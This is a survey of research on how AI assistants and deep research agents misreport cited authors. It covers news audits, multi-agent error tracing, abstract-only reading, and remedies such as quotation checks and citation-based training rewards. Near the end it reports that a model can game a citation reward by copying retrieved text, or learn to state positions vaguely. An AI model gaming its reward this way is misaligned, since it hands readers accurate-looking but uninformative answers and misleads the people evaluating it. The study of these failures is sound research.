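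A one-sided answer may still report every cited author correctly. If a user asks why the national minimum wage should rise, an assistant could set out Okafor's case accurately but give a poor picture of the debate by never mentioning Lind, who opposes the increase. An answer can also pass as balanced while misstating both authors, for example by describing Okafor as an opponent of the increase and Lind as a supporter.

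The questions also invite one-sided answers. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A person who asks this wants reasons on one side, and giving only those is arguably just answering the question. The counterargument is that the question presents a disputed claim as fact, and a user who doesn't know it is disputed won't find out from a one-sided answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode why bottled water should be banned and then why it should not be, and each report mostly argued for the side in the question.

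This result is closer to sycophancy and the loss of minority views than to misreporting. Because an assistant can't misquote a critic it never cites, the result matters only indirectly to how assistants represent an author's position.

### Journalists check what assistants did with their own news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, organized an audit with the BBC for their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put a shared set of 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added their own questions. 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers in 14 languages, and the main figures cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

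Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", so that journalists could judge how the assistants handled reporting from the journalists' own organization. They rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant that the error could materially mislead a reader.

In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. On its web page for the study, the EBU sums this up as AI "routinely" misrepresenting news content, but the 45 percent includes a lot that isn't misrepresentation, such as answers that lacked context or links or were out of date.

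In one case, a Copilot response to BBC journalists described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was out of date, but the response may have accurately reflected what the BBC reported at the time.

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers. Most of these answers came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers. The rate for the other three assistants together was about 18 percent, based on the counts in the appendix. Of Gemini's answers, 42 percent had no direct link to any source, and 54 percent made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links with no CBC pages. The EBU and BBC suggest that the opening request to use a particular broadcaster may have caused this, because Gemini named the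 broadcaster without finding its pages. Ordinary users who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see fewer false attributions.

### Quotations, opinions and the broadcaster's own reporting

Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12 percent had significant issues with the quotation. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot. In one case, a BBC article quoted the leader of the Unite union objecting to "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "compensation". The altered quotation largely preserved her position but made her sound milder.

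Perplexity changed the meaning of another quotation, in which the European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity replaced those words with "remain unmet" but kept the quotation marks, which turned a refusal to negotiate the criteria into a judgment that Türkiye had not met them. In a separate answer, ChatGPT quoted a remark accurately but attributed it to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister.

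Only 6 percent of answers had significant problems with separating opinion from fact, the criterion closest to stance, and the four assistants hardly differed. Copilot, for instance, stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, without attributing the claim to Alexandr Vondra, the Czech politician whose interview was its source. The five error types don't quite cover this case, because the assistant doesn't attribute the view to anyone.

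Some answers also attributed to a broadcaster a position it had never taken. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. It also reported a line from a satirical Radio France column, about the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla, as an ordinary observation. This is a rare documented case of an assistant misreading irony, though the audit has no separate count of them.

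Two figures in the appendix measure fidelity more directly than the headline figure does. When journalists found a significant inaccuracy, they also recorded whether the answer had misreported their own organization's content while citing it. The counts for the four assistants add up to 288 such answers, about 13 percent of the roughly 2,200 that used or mentioned that content. In 141 answers, about 6 percent of the same group, the journalists found significant problems with opinions or slant added in the broadcaster's name, and 64 of those answers came from Gemini. The form didn't ask whether an answer had reversed what the source said, so most of the 288 may well have just gotten numbers, dates or sequences of events wrong.

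Journalists know their own reporting better than an outside judge would, but they also have an interest in how it is treated, and their employers want AI companies to pay attention and regulators to act. Project teams reviewed every significant issue to confirm it was real, but did not systematically review the answers that had passed. This removed false alarms but would have left missed errors in place.

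The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with problems with opinion and fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. The questions and product versions had also changed, and the rounds included only 362 and 237 answers. The assistants probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and they have changed again since mid-2025.

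### Tools built for academic papers

None of these three audits covers Elicit, Consensus, Scite or Asta, which search academic papers and answer questions with citations to them. These tools' error rates could be higher or lower than those above. A tool that searches only papers won't cite a supplement seller's blog on a medical question. But papers are longer than most web pages, their conclusions depend more on qualifiers, and their full text is often behind a paywall.

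The closest evidence comes from tests of general research products. Zyskind found that 34 of 43 claims about earlier papers overstated what those papers covered, and the two meteorology experts in Al Kalbani's test judged that all three literature reviews presented too much consensus. Both tests involved people who knew the research well, but neither measured how often a citation reverses the cited author's position.

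A better audit could follow Wakeling's survey, in which researchers each judged one real citation of their own work. An auditor could have a scholarly tool write one sentence about each of 1,000 papers and ask the authors whether it reports their position. If the tool inverted the position of 1 percent of the papers, the authors would find about ten inversions, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Mixing in unlabeled sentences written by people would show whether the respondents are simply touchy about being cited, and would give a rate for human writers from the same judges. Asking each author whether the sentence leaves out a criticism they had made would give a first estimate of flattening, which none of the three audits measured.

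### The rates side by side

Units are easy to mix up when comparing audits. Seo and colleagues write that Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in a 2023 audit of search engines, found that only 51.5 percent of "cited statements" are fully supported. That figure was the share of all generated sentences that had full support from their citations, and sentences without any citation counted as failures. Of the citations, 74.5 percent supported the sentence they were attached to. A reader who relied on Seo and colleagues' description would think that citations were much worse than Liu, Zhang and Liang found.

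Ranges in the table run from the best system to the worst. The ranges for Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cover only the deep research modes, and the upper end of their citation range uses the lower of the two figures for Gemini. Only Seo and colleagues counted inversions separately.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Unit | Rate | Separate count of inversions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Page argues the opposite (inversion) | Citation | 1.1% | Yes |
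| Seo and colleagues | Claim stronger or broader than on the page (amplification) | Citation | 7.1% | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | Claim from a side remark or another context | Citation | 6.1% | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | Claim missing from the page (unsupported citation) | Citation | 24.5% | Yes |
| Seo and colleagues | At least one claim missing or out of context | Response | 35.6–91.8% | No |
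| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Cited source doesn't support the statement | Citation | 21–60% | No |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | No listed source supports the statement | Relevant statement | 12.5–97.5% | No |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | One side of the debate missing | Answer to a debate question | 54.7–94.8% | No |
| EBU and BBC | Significant sourcing problem | Answer | 31% | No |
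| EBU and BBC | Significant problem with a quotation | Answer with a quotation | 12% | No |
| EBU and BBC | Opinion and fact confused, or opinion wrongly attributed | Answer | 6% | No |
| EBU and BBC | Broadcaster's own content seriously misreported | Answer using that content | About 13% | No |
| EBU and BBC | Opinion or slant added in the broadcaster's name | Answer using that content | About 6% | No |

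## Tests of secondhand sources and abstract-only reading in AI systems

An audit can show that an assistant misreported an author, but it rarely shows what the assistant had read before writing. Relying on secondhand accounts and reading only abstracts are two suspected causes of such errors in people. To test whether they also cause errors in AI systems, researchers need a record of the text the model received.

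Hirsch and colleagues had such records for AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which ranked first, second and third among open-source deep research systems on a public benchmark. In each system, the orchestrator (the agent that assembles the final report) is designed to work largely from other agents' notes rather than the original sources.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

When Hirsch and colleagues checked a sentence against the material its agent had received, they assumed that this material was correct. An agent that faithfully repeats another agent's invention therefore passes. GPT-5 mini did the checking in four steps:

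1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside any supporting passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the sentence is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. If these don't support the whole sentence, its citations are insufficient.

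Suppose an orchestrator receives this note: "Small increases did not reduce employment in two states (Lind). Okafor wants a higher national minimum wage. The payroll data leave out small firms (news article)."

| Error | Sentence in the report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Small increases reduced staff turnover (Lind)." | The note has nothing on turnover. |
| Uncited input | "Okafor wants a higher national minimum wage (Lind)." | The note gives no source for this. |
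| Uncited output | "Small increases did not reduce employment in two states." | The orchestrator dropped the reference to Lind. |
| Insufficient citations | "Small increases did not reduce employment in two states, but the data leave out small firms (Lind)." | The second half came from the news article. |

Only the hallucination misstates a source's content. The others are referencing errors, though they can leave a claim cited to a source that doesn't contain it.

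The judge is fairly lenient about hallucinations because its instructions count a sentence as fully supported if the input covers most of its information. A sentence that drops a "probably" from the input might well pass. The judge's labels matched the human annotators' on 76 percent of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

### One page or many

The table covers the agents that write in their own words, except AI-Q's planner. A mistake is any of the four errors.

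| System | Agent | Model | Main input | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | Searcher | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| AI-Q | Searcher | Search company's own | All pages from one query | 62.0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | Summaries and extracts of many pages | 46.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Many search results and pages | 50.0% |
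| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Summaries and extracts of many pages | 70.8% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | Other agents' notes | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | The reporter's draft and other agents' notes | 16.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Other agents' notes | 30.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Other agents' notes and page summaries | 92.5% |

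Agents that condense a single page make mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of their sentences, while researcher agents, which combine many pages, make them in 46.6 to 70.8 percent. Weaker models don't explain the whole gap. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for both tasks, and its error rate rises from 14.9 percent on single pages to 50.0 percent when it combines many. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano had a far lower error rate on single pages than the larger GPT-5 mini had on many.

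Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a summary of one page uses that page's address as its citation and so almost can't have a citation mistake. But 92 percent of the mistakes by MS-Agent's researcher were hallucinations, so about 43 percent of its sentences included something its input didn't support.

This is good evidence that merging sources causes errors, separately from any caused by reading them secondhand. If distance from the source were the main problem, the orchestrators would do worst, but in AI-Q and MS-Agent they do better than the researcher agents, probably because they run stronger models. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator does worst even though it runs the same model as its researcher agents, but it also has the most material to merge. It often attributed an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

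### Where the errors in the final report began

In AI-Q's final reports, citations supported 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed them. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the failures to the system's orchestrator and 14.8 percent to its researcher. About 31 percent of the failures were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Very roughly, then, one sentence in eight in the final reports contained a hallucination.

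The researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet the tracing method attributes few of the final errors to it. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The method also misses some of the researcher's mistakes because it works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent that did something wrong. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that the notes were mostly sound.

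When an error does begin in the notes, the orchestrator can make it harder to spot as it passes it on. In one case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a Google cloud service, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduled limits and kept the citation. In another, a researcher credited an OECD survey with pension fund figures that came from other documents, and the orchestrator copied both the figures and the wrong source, the same kind of error made by the scholars who copied the distorted Ortega passage.

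### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited.

Among sentences that need a citation, citation recall is the share that their citations support. Citation precision is, roughly, the share of citations that belong with their sentence. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

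| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 |
| Uncited information barred | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 |
| Raw snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 |

Each repair raised recall by about 5 points without hurting the overall quality of the reports. That is a small gain given the uncertainty. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the snippet version would be

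√(3.9² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.7

which is larger than the gain itself. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more decisive, but the published results give only the separate standard errors.

The snippet repair comes close to a fair test of the secondhand explanation, because the same system answers the same questions with and without an intermediary's account. I think the result weakly supports that explanation. Precision rose more with snippets than with the instruction, but the instruction raised recall just as much while leaving the notes in place. The snippets also removed the work of an unreliable small model, so the benefit may come from losing a bad intermediary, and a good one might have done no harm.

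### Crediting a source the assistant never opened

*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) describes a more literal case of secondhand citing. Ouilhet Olmos built a personal agent, Alicia, that answers questions from an archive of notes. In one answer, Alicia credited the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio with the idea that courage requires vulnerability, because it means feeling the body's fear signal instead of suppressing it. The answer linked to a note on one of Damasio's books, but Alicia had not retrieved that note. It had read an essay of its own that discussed Damasio, but did not cite it. The note contained only the book's details and a general remark about feeling and thinking.

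A reviewer checked 33 such citations. One was too unclear to classify, and the table shows the others.

| Support in the cited note | Alicia had retrieved the note | Alicia knew it only through another text |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 2 |
| Partial | 1 | 7 |
| None | 5 | 6 |
| Not checked | 0 | 5 |

Of the citations the reviewer could check, half of the direct ones had full support, compared with 2 of the 15 secondhand ones. Similar shares had no support, 42 percent of the direct citations and 40 percent of the secondhand ones. Secondhand citing therefore seems to have turned full support into partial support, as we would expect if an intermediary adds its own interpretation. The numbers are tiny and come from three prompts, one small model and one reviewer, who compared the citations with notes about books, not with the books. Ouilhet Olmos makes no claim about how often other systems do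 this.

Alicia sometimes acknowledged the source honestly, opening with the Spanish for "according to the vault's synthesis." The citation-counting software scored such answers zero because it recognized only linked references.

### Five pages, one guess

An assistant that reads secondhand accounts also has to notice when they all rely on the same source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests this with invented facts, so that no model can already know the answer. In one scenario, five web pages agree that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all depend on an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the forum post.

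Across 100 scenarios like this, seven of twelve models presented the claim as established 29 to 96 percent of the time. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so at most 5 percent of the time. These five also accepted 79 to 100 percent of matching claims that had independent records behind them, so they weren't just cautious about everything.

The models' success depended partly on how the original source was written. When Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral tone, only the references between pages showed a shared origin. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet now accepted most of the claims with a shared origin, so they had probably been reacting to the forum post's obvious weakness. An article that misreports Lind in a confident tone would lack that clue.

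Jiao and colleagues also tested what happens when one step of a system passes its findings to the next. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged the evidence in 97 of the 100 weak cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced this to 3.

This is weaker evidence against secondhand summaries than it first appears, because GPT-4o also called the claim established in 72 of the 100 cases when it answered from the pages themselves. The summary seems to have added few errors. It left out a doubt that GPT-4o could express when asked, but GPT-4o usually left that doubt out of its ordinary answers too.

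### Retelling a text several times

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tests whether small losses add up when a text is retold several times, mainly by translating it through a series of languages and models. Longer and more complicated chains generally distorted the text more, and the choice of intermediate languages also mattered.

Repeated paraphrasing kept making radiology sentences more certain but hardly changed research findings after the first round. One possible reason, according to Belem and colleagues, is that the radiology sentences started with more expressions of uncertainty (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the research findings). If a finding's only such expression is a single "may", later rounds have nothing left to remove once that word is gone.

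These chains kept the text at roughly the same length, whereas the agents in a research system usually shorten it. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) separates the effects of shortening and retelling in an experiment with people. Some participants shortened a summary of a study that someone else had already shortened, while a control group shortened the original summary. The shortening chains preserved fewer key phrases at every step. They especially lost outcomes and conclusions, and less important details often moved to the front.

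That is the best evidence here that retelling itself distorts an author's position, but it concerns human writers. Researchers could easily repeat the test with language models, and I expect the result would depend heavily on the model.

### What a model remembers about a paper

A model can also rely on secondhand accounts that are not in its input, because its training data may contain one copy of a famous paper and thousands of sentences by other people about it. For Stang's critique of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, nearly all of those sentences would present the critique as support for the scale.

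Direct tests of whether models rely on secondhand accounts when they describe papers are hard to find. The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models fall for popular myths less often than people do. That result may not extend to the miscitations of Stang, because many writers have debunked the myths in print but hardly anyone has corrected those citations.

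Memory can also influence a summary when the model is given text to work from. Hirsch and colleagues found that a sentence in an AI-Q report, about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food, included material that was not in the orchestrator's input. Some of that material did appear in the cited paper, and they suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject. Memory brought this sentence closer to the source, but it could make a summary of a widely misreported paper less accurate.

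Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's prior belief in a finding and how the model changed the certainty with which it was stated. Prior belief is therefore unlikely to explain why models drop hedges in general, though models could still repeat particular mistakes about particular papers.

A simple test would use papers with a documented history of being misreported, such as Stang's critique or Porter and Jick's letter on addiction. A model would describe each paper from memory, then again with the full text provided. If the common mistake appeared only in the first description, the likely cause would be secondhand accounts the model had learned in training.

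### Do abstracts claim more than the rest of the paper?

Some developers try to reduce reliance on secondhand accounts. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface that separates a source's own evidence from evidence it takes from another source, and sometimes lets the reader open the other source. *SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that follows a reference back to the original paper to avoid a "potentially distorted secondary reference", but the system adds only the paper's abstract to the model's input, and abstract-only reading is also a suspected cause of error.

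*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of abstracts with the papers behind them. It used articles from eight MDPI journals. GPT-OSS 120B read each full article, identified its main result, and scored how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). About 14,000 articles had all three scores.

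In six journals covering subjects from farming to electronics and health care, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections. The humanities result is based on only 193 articles, because most of the others had no separate discussion or conclusions.

Thelwall concludes that a model relying on abstracts may be overconfident. The study shows that abstracts could mislead a model this way, but it did not compare summaries of abstracts with summaries of full texts. A model with the full text also reads the conclusions, which in some of the journals were even stronger than the abstract, so more text would help only if the model gave weight to the discussion.

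One model did all the scoring and received the sections together, so what it had learned about typical abstracts could have influenced the scores. Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how a language model interprets the text. That is reasonable for this model, but other models may interpret the same sections differently.

Abstracts may also be getting bolder. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, counted hedges such as "may" and "suggest" in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine learning and language technology conferences. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, hedges fell 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With an average abstract of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level.

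Jang and colleagues think authors' use of language models is removing cautious language. The timing fits, but the field's subjects and methods changed over the same years. The researchers limit their claim to these conferences, and they didn't count hedges in the body of the papers. If the body lost as many hedges, an abstract would be no more misleading than before. But the full papers grew by 48 percent while the abstracts stayed the same length, so an abstract now has to leave out more.

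### Summaries from abstracts and from full texts

Several researchers have given models both abstracts and full papers, though mostly to study other questions. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, had two models write plain-language summaries of biomedical papers, once from the abstract and once from the whole article. The summaries written from abstracts scored better on an average of eleven measures of readability, factual consistency and similarity to a human-written summary.

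Results on the three factual measures alone are mixed. When Qwen3.5 summarized one set of papers without examples or extra training, its summaries from full text scored higher on two of these measures, and its summaries from abstracts scored higher on the third. For the other model, summaries from abstracts scored higher on all three. None of the eleven measures assesses how strongly a summary states a finding.

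Both models are also very small, with around a billion parameters. An average article in one of the datasets is about 65 times as long as its abstract, and such small models may process that much text poorly. Larger models may not have this problem. Evgin and colleagues also describe an earlier system, LaySummX, that got better factuality scores from abstracts on both sets of papers.

In a different task, ranking papers, a model did better with the full text, though the abstract gave it most of what it needed. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) had a model rank 100 papers and compared the ranking with human reviewers' judgments. Agreement ranged from about 0.40 to 0.70 with the full paper and from 0.30 to 0.66 with the abstract, depending on the settings.

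Nobody seems to have tested whether a capable model states the same finding more strongly when it has only the abstract than when it has the full article, though this is the comparison that matters most for authors. Reading only abstracts can't fully explain overstated findings, since the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested also broadened claims when they had the full article.

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu and colleagues note that some earlier datasets for checking claims contain only abstracts as evidence, so a citation checker built on them could not catch an abstract that overstates the paper's findings.

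### Tools that read only the abstract

Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, sometimes reads only abstracts. According to *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, its Quick mode summarizes up to ten papers from their abstracts alone. The Pro and Deep modes use full papers if these are open access or the user has linked a university library, and otherwise use abstracts too. This was the case in September 2025 and may have changed. It is harder to find out what other tools do when a paper is paywalled.

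The librarian Amy Bergeron asked Consensus about two ways of rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery. Its Quick mode answer was that pedicled flaps, which stay attached to their blood supply, cause more complications than free flaps, while its Pro mode answer was that they cause fewer. When McGill OSS repeated the question, the answer in both modes was that pedicled flaps cause fewer, so the abstracts may not explain the earlier contradiction.

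Consensus also gave different answers to the same question within a single mode. When asked three times in Quick mode about taking acetaminophen during pregnancy, it gave two answers that warned of possible harm to the child's development. Only the third answer added that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might be responsible. Researchers testing abstract-only reading would therefore have to ask each question many times in both modes, or they could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the abstracts.

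## Trials of ways to prevent or catch misstatement

The simplest remedies have had mixed results. Asking for accuracy and lowering the temperature each helped in one experiment and made things worse in another, and giving a research system raw snippets instead of notes improved its citations only slightly. Developers have gone further by steering models as they write, training them to cite better and checking their drafts, but readers still have to catch the misstatements that remain.

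### Steering a summary towards the source's stance

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *P3SUM*. They first had six models summarize news articles, then used a classifier to label each article and summary as left, center or right. The label changed in more than half of the summaries, and about a quarter shifted to the partisan extremes. The reference summaries that researchers use to train and score such models were no better. The label changed in 57 percent of them in one dataset and 61 percent in another.

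Their own system, P3SUM, is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and refines the whole summary over 1,000 steps, unlike an ordinary language model, which writes one word after another. Each step works like this:

1. The model predicts the finished summary from the current noisy version.
2. The classifier estimates how well that prediction matches the article's political label.
3. The system shifts the prediction in the direction that would improve the match.
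4. It adds some noise back, less each time, and starts the next step.

The third step is

adjusted prediction = prediction + λ × gradient of the classifier's score for the article's label

where the gradient is the direction that raises the score fastest, and λ sets how far to move.

On three sets of news articles, P3SUM's summaries kept the article's label 54 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 54 percent for the best competing model on each set. The paper gives the largest improvement as 13.7 percent, a relative figure equal to 6.7 percentage points. Without the steering, P3SUM's rate fell from 54 to 34 percent on one set but only from 55 to 52 percent on another.

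The steering clearly affects the label, but the same classifier both guided and graded the summaries, so P3SUM may partly have learned to produce text that the classifier scores well. The classifier also gave some odd labels, such as marking "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change" as right-leaning. Some of the stance changes in the first experiment may therefore be classifier mistakes.

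A political label is also much coarser than a stance. Lind and Okafor could both count as left-leaning economists, and a summary that reversed Lind's view of the national minimum wage might keep the left-leaning label. The method can catch an inversion or a flattening only if the error shifts the summary's political leaning, and it isn't designed to catch amplification or unsupported citations. It is also slow, and Liu, Feng and colleagues warn that others could use it to push summaries towards the extremes.

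### A quotation for every claim

In a newer approach, the model quotes the words that support each claim. Software can then compare the quotation with the source character by character, without relying on a judge. This check would have caught the quotations that Perplexity altered in the EBU and BBC audit.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions written from four clinical guidelines. Every model received the same sections of the guidelines and had to attach an exact quotation to each claim. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), though both annotators co-wrote the paper.

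The table shows six of the models. For the last column, a language model searched the sections for evidence missing from the quotations.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
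| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's very poor result in the middle column is mostly due to quoting too little. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin, not the week. The search found the missing evidence for most such claims.

The judge's labels for the faulty claims are more relevant to misstatement. Across all 14 models, about 6 percent of the claims with an exact quotation amplified the source by making a recommendation stronger, applying it to more people or turning an association into a cause. The true share may be higher, because the judge gave each faulty claim only one label, usually unsupported additions. On this measure Claude Opus 5 (8.4 percent) is much closer to GPT-5 mini (5.3 percent). Only 2 of the 7,049 claims contradicted their quotation.

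So a model can put an exact quotation next to a claim that exaggerates it. The quotation still helps, because a reader can see the "should" in the source beside the "must" in the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether having to quote makes a model represent sources more faithfully, since it was designed to test how well models quote.

The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it could not tell whether the model had cut the quotation misleadingly. The four examples below quote Lind's exact words but cut them misleadingly.

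| Sentence about Lind | Quotation | Error | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lind calls for a higher national minimum wage." | "argue for a higher national minimum wage" | Misattribution and inversion | "Okafor uses results like these to" |
| "Lind finds that the increases reduced employment." | "reduce employment in either of the two states" | Inversion | "probably did not" |
| "Lind shows that minimum wage increases do not reduce employment." | "did not reduce employment" | Amplification | "small", "probably", "two states" |
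| "Lind examines Okafor's proposal." | "Okafor uses results like these to argue for a higher national minimum wage" | Flattening | "I reject that proposal" |

Requiring whole sentences would fix the second and third rows and expose the first. The fourth would still pass, because the rejection is in the next sentence.

Clinical guidelines are an easy test of whether models confuse one author with another, because they mostly give recommendations and seldom set out an opponent's view at length. Zhang and colleagues call their setup close to the best case. When they told the models to quote support for every point of a claim, most improved, but a gap remained. Quoting also can't help much when an assistant can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

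### Rewarding supported citations in training

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to cite better. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward that scores citations claim by claim. An LLM judge rates how well the cited text supports the claim (recall) and whether that text contains key information relevant to it (precision). The reward combines the two ratings into an F1 score. A factual claim that needs a citation but has none gets a recall of zero.

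If a model writes that Lind found job losses, and Lind's text is relevant but doesn't support the claim, precision is 1, recall is 0 and F1 is 0. If the model only drops "probably" from a claim and the judge gives half marks for support, precision is still 1, but recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The reward therefore discourages inversion and unsupported citations and, less strongly, amplification.

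"Lind examines Okafor's proposal" and "Lind rejects Okafor's proposal" would both get the full score of 1. The vaguer sentence is safer because it claims less that the judge could mark wrong. A reward like this could conceivably teach a model to describe authors' positions vaguely, unless another part of the training rewards stating what authors think.

The reward is adapted from one that Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used in *DR Tulu* to train a small deep research model. On a benchmark of literature questions that also scores citations, the untrained model with search tools scored 57.2. Its score rose to 72.3 after it learned to imitate GPT-5's research sessions, and to 88.3 after reinforcement learning.

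The citation reward may have had little to do with this. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without it, the two versions had similar overall scores, though their citation accuracy could still have differed. They credit the gains to the other main reward, a set of grading criteria written for each question and updated during training.

Shao and colleagues also note that a model can game such a reward by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence is almost always supported by its source. They countered this with grading criteria that penalize copying. The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs, but the finished model costs about a fifth of a cent per question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's deep research.

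*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes training a model for a narrower skill, identifying a missing citation. The model sees a passage from a published paper with a citation missing, searches for candidates, and is rewarded for choosing the paper that the author cited. This should help it find the right source, but the reward doesn't depend on what the passage says about that source. If the passage wrongly cites Stang's critique of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale as support for the scale, the model is still rewarded for choosing the critique.

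The most direct way to train a model against inversion is still the one Zahraei and colleagues tried, which counted the faithful summary as the better answer.

### OpenScholar and its expert comparison

Other systems have the model review its own answers. The best-known example for academic papers is OpenScholar, from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and cites sources for its claims. The model also criticizes and revises its own answer in a "self-feedback loop" to improve accuracy, coverage and citations.

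Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine compared OpenScholar's literature reviews with reviews by PhD students and postdocs. They preferred the machine's version 51 percent of the time for one system and 70 percent for another, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). The article calls the second system ScholarQABench, but according to Ai2 that is the name of the benchmark, so the two figures must belong to two versions of OpenScholar. An assistant that relied on the article instead of the study could easily repeat the mistake.

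The machine's reviews won mainly because they covered more. They averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the human-written reviews averaged 424.

An expert making this comparison would notice that OpenScholar had reversed an author's position only if they already knew the paper or looked it up. Even then, they might prefer OpenScholar's review because it covered everything else better. A flattened position would be even harder to notice. Longer reviews also leave more room for misstatements, which experts don't penalize when they choose a review for its coverage.

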